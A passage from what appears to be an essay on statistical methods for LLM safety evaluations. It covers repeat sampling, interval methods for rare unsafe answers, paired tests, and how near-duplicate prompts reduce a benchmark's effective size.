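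Some of the apparent instability came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to 154 of the requests, but the judge labeled the identical answers inconsistently for nine of those requests.

Claims about single prompts need far more repeats per prompt than claims about averages across prompts. If a model complies with a request about half the time, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 answers. A prompt that draws an unsafe answer 5% of the time will draw none in 36% of tests with 20 repeats.

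Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues that failure rates matter because a deployed model receives the same request many times. On about 90 prompts, models that scored similarly with three answers per prompt had noticeably different failure rates with many more answers. But the short test ran only at a temperature of zero, while the longer one also used 0.5 and 0.8, so temperature, rather than the extra repeats, may explain some of the difference.

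Repeats can also expose faults in a test. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) drew 50 answers to each question on four ability tests. They examined 18 school mathematics questions that a large model consistently got "wrong" with much the same answer, and found that 44% were mislabeled or ambiguous. A safety evaluator could use the same check to find prompts on which the judge makes mistakes.

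Their results may also contain another kind of fault. The best and worst single runs of Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,319 mathematics problems were 18.6 points apart. Given their published standard errors, 50 independent runs should span about 3 points, which was the range for another model of the same size. Something besides ordinary repeat noise, perhaps a faulty run, probably affected Llama's scores.

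For a claim about a fixed test set, repeats can also help bound the error in the score. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget for 1,100 of the 4,400 answers. If a model always gets the same result on a given task, one run per task gives exactly the right score, but the evaluator can't know that it does. They therefore run every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, then use the number of disagreements to bound the possible error. In 15 of 16 cases, this gave narrower intervals on average than picking 1,100 answers at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

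### Few prompts or few failures

The calculations so far assume that averages follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when there are few prompts or hardly any failures. These are 95% intervals for an unsafe rate measured on 50 prompts with one answer each:

| Method | No unsafe answers | Two unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −1.4% to 9.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
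| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 0% to 7.1% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.05% to 7.0% | 1.2% to 13.5% |

The normal approximation estimates the variance from the observed rate, so the interval has no width when that rate is zero. With two failures, the interval includes negative rates, which are impossible. If the true unsafe rate is 2%, a test of 50 prompts will find no failures 36% of the time, and each time the supposed 95% interval will run from 0% to 0% and miss the true rate.

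Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked these methods on simulated tests. With 100 questions and true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did so much less often with fewer questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper-Pearson intervals, which guarantee their coverage by being wider than necessary.

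*Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that bootstrap intervals don't help when two models never disagree. If they agree on all 50 prompts, every resample contains only zeros, so the interval has zero width. The exact upper limit on how often they disagree, after n prompts without a disagreement, is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 50 prompts this is 7.1%, so two models with identical results could still differ by several percentage points.

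An exact test can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose A fails on five of 50 prompts, B fails on none, and each model answers each prompt once. The paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.02. McNemar's exact test uses only the five prompts on which the models differ. Its p-value is the probability that five fair coin flips all land the same way, which is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.06. If A alone failed on a sixth prompt, the p-value would be 0.03.

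When questions come in related groups, Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's grouped standard errors were also too small if there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. That model had an advantage because the simulated data were generated from its own assumptions. In further simulations with mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian intervals were still generally at least as reliable as the normal ones.

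Better methods for calculating intervals describe the uncertainty correctly but can't reduce it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for rare harms, the lower limit of an exact interval often stays at zero unless the sample is very large.

### Why near-copies add little

A language model can write hundreds of extra prompts in minutes, which seems to make the shortage of prompts easy to fix. But if the new prompts are variations on the old ones, a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the rest. They then behave like repeats. For families of m prompts, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor of

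1 + (m − 1) × r,

where r is now the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same family. Dividing the number of prompts by this factor gives the number of independent prompts they are worth. Suppose an evaluator has nine variations written for each of her 50 requests:

| Correlation r | Variance factor | What the 500 prompts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 179 |
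| 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 61 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 50 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand variations of each request would be worth only about 100 independent prompts in total.

Human-made test sets have the same problem. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, compared the text of its 200 harmful queries and found that only 162 were effectively unique. All the duplicates came from one source. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, were nearly identical to others in the set. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

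Correlation between prompts can undermine calculations that count every prompt as independent. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test without failures should change an evaluator's mind. The evaluator needs to see no failures on 138 roughly independent prompts to halve the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. Kaur counts AdvBench's 520 prompts as more than enough. But if those prompts came in families of five with a correlation of 0.7 within each family, they would be equivalent to about 137 independent prompts, just short of the number needed.

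Similar wording is only a rough guide to the correlation r, because a small change of wording sometimes changes the response. The evaluator can estimate r from the results, or average the results within each family first, as with repeats, so that r isn't needed. Generating prompts automatically still helps if it produces different requests. *SafetyFlow* (2025), a system that built a benchmark of more than 20,000 prompts in four days, includes a step that removes similar prompts.

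An evaluator who wants several wordings can spread them over different requests, so that a format that happens to suit one model affects a few of its answers instead of all of them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, varied the instructions, format and worked examples from question to question, whereas other researchers had changed them only between complete runs. On ability tests, this gave equally stable scores with less than half the computation. An evaluator comparing two models should still give both the same wording of each request.
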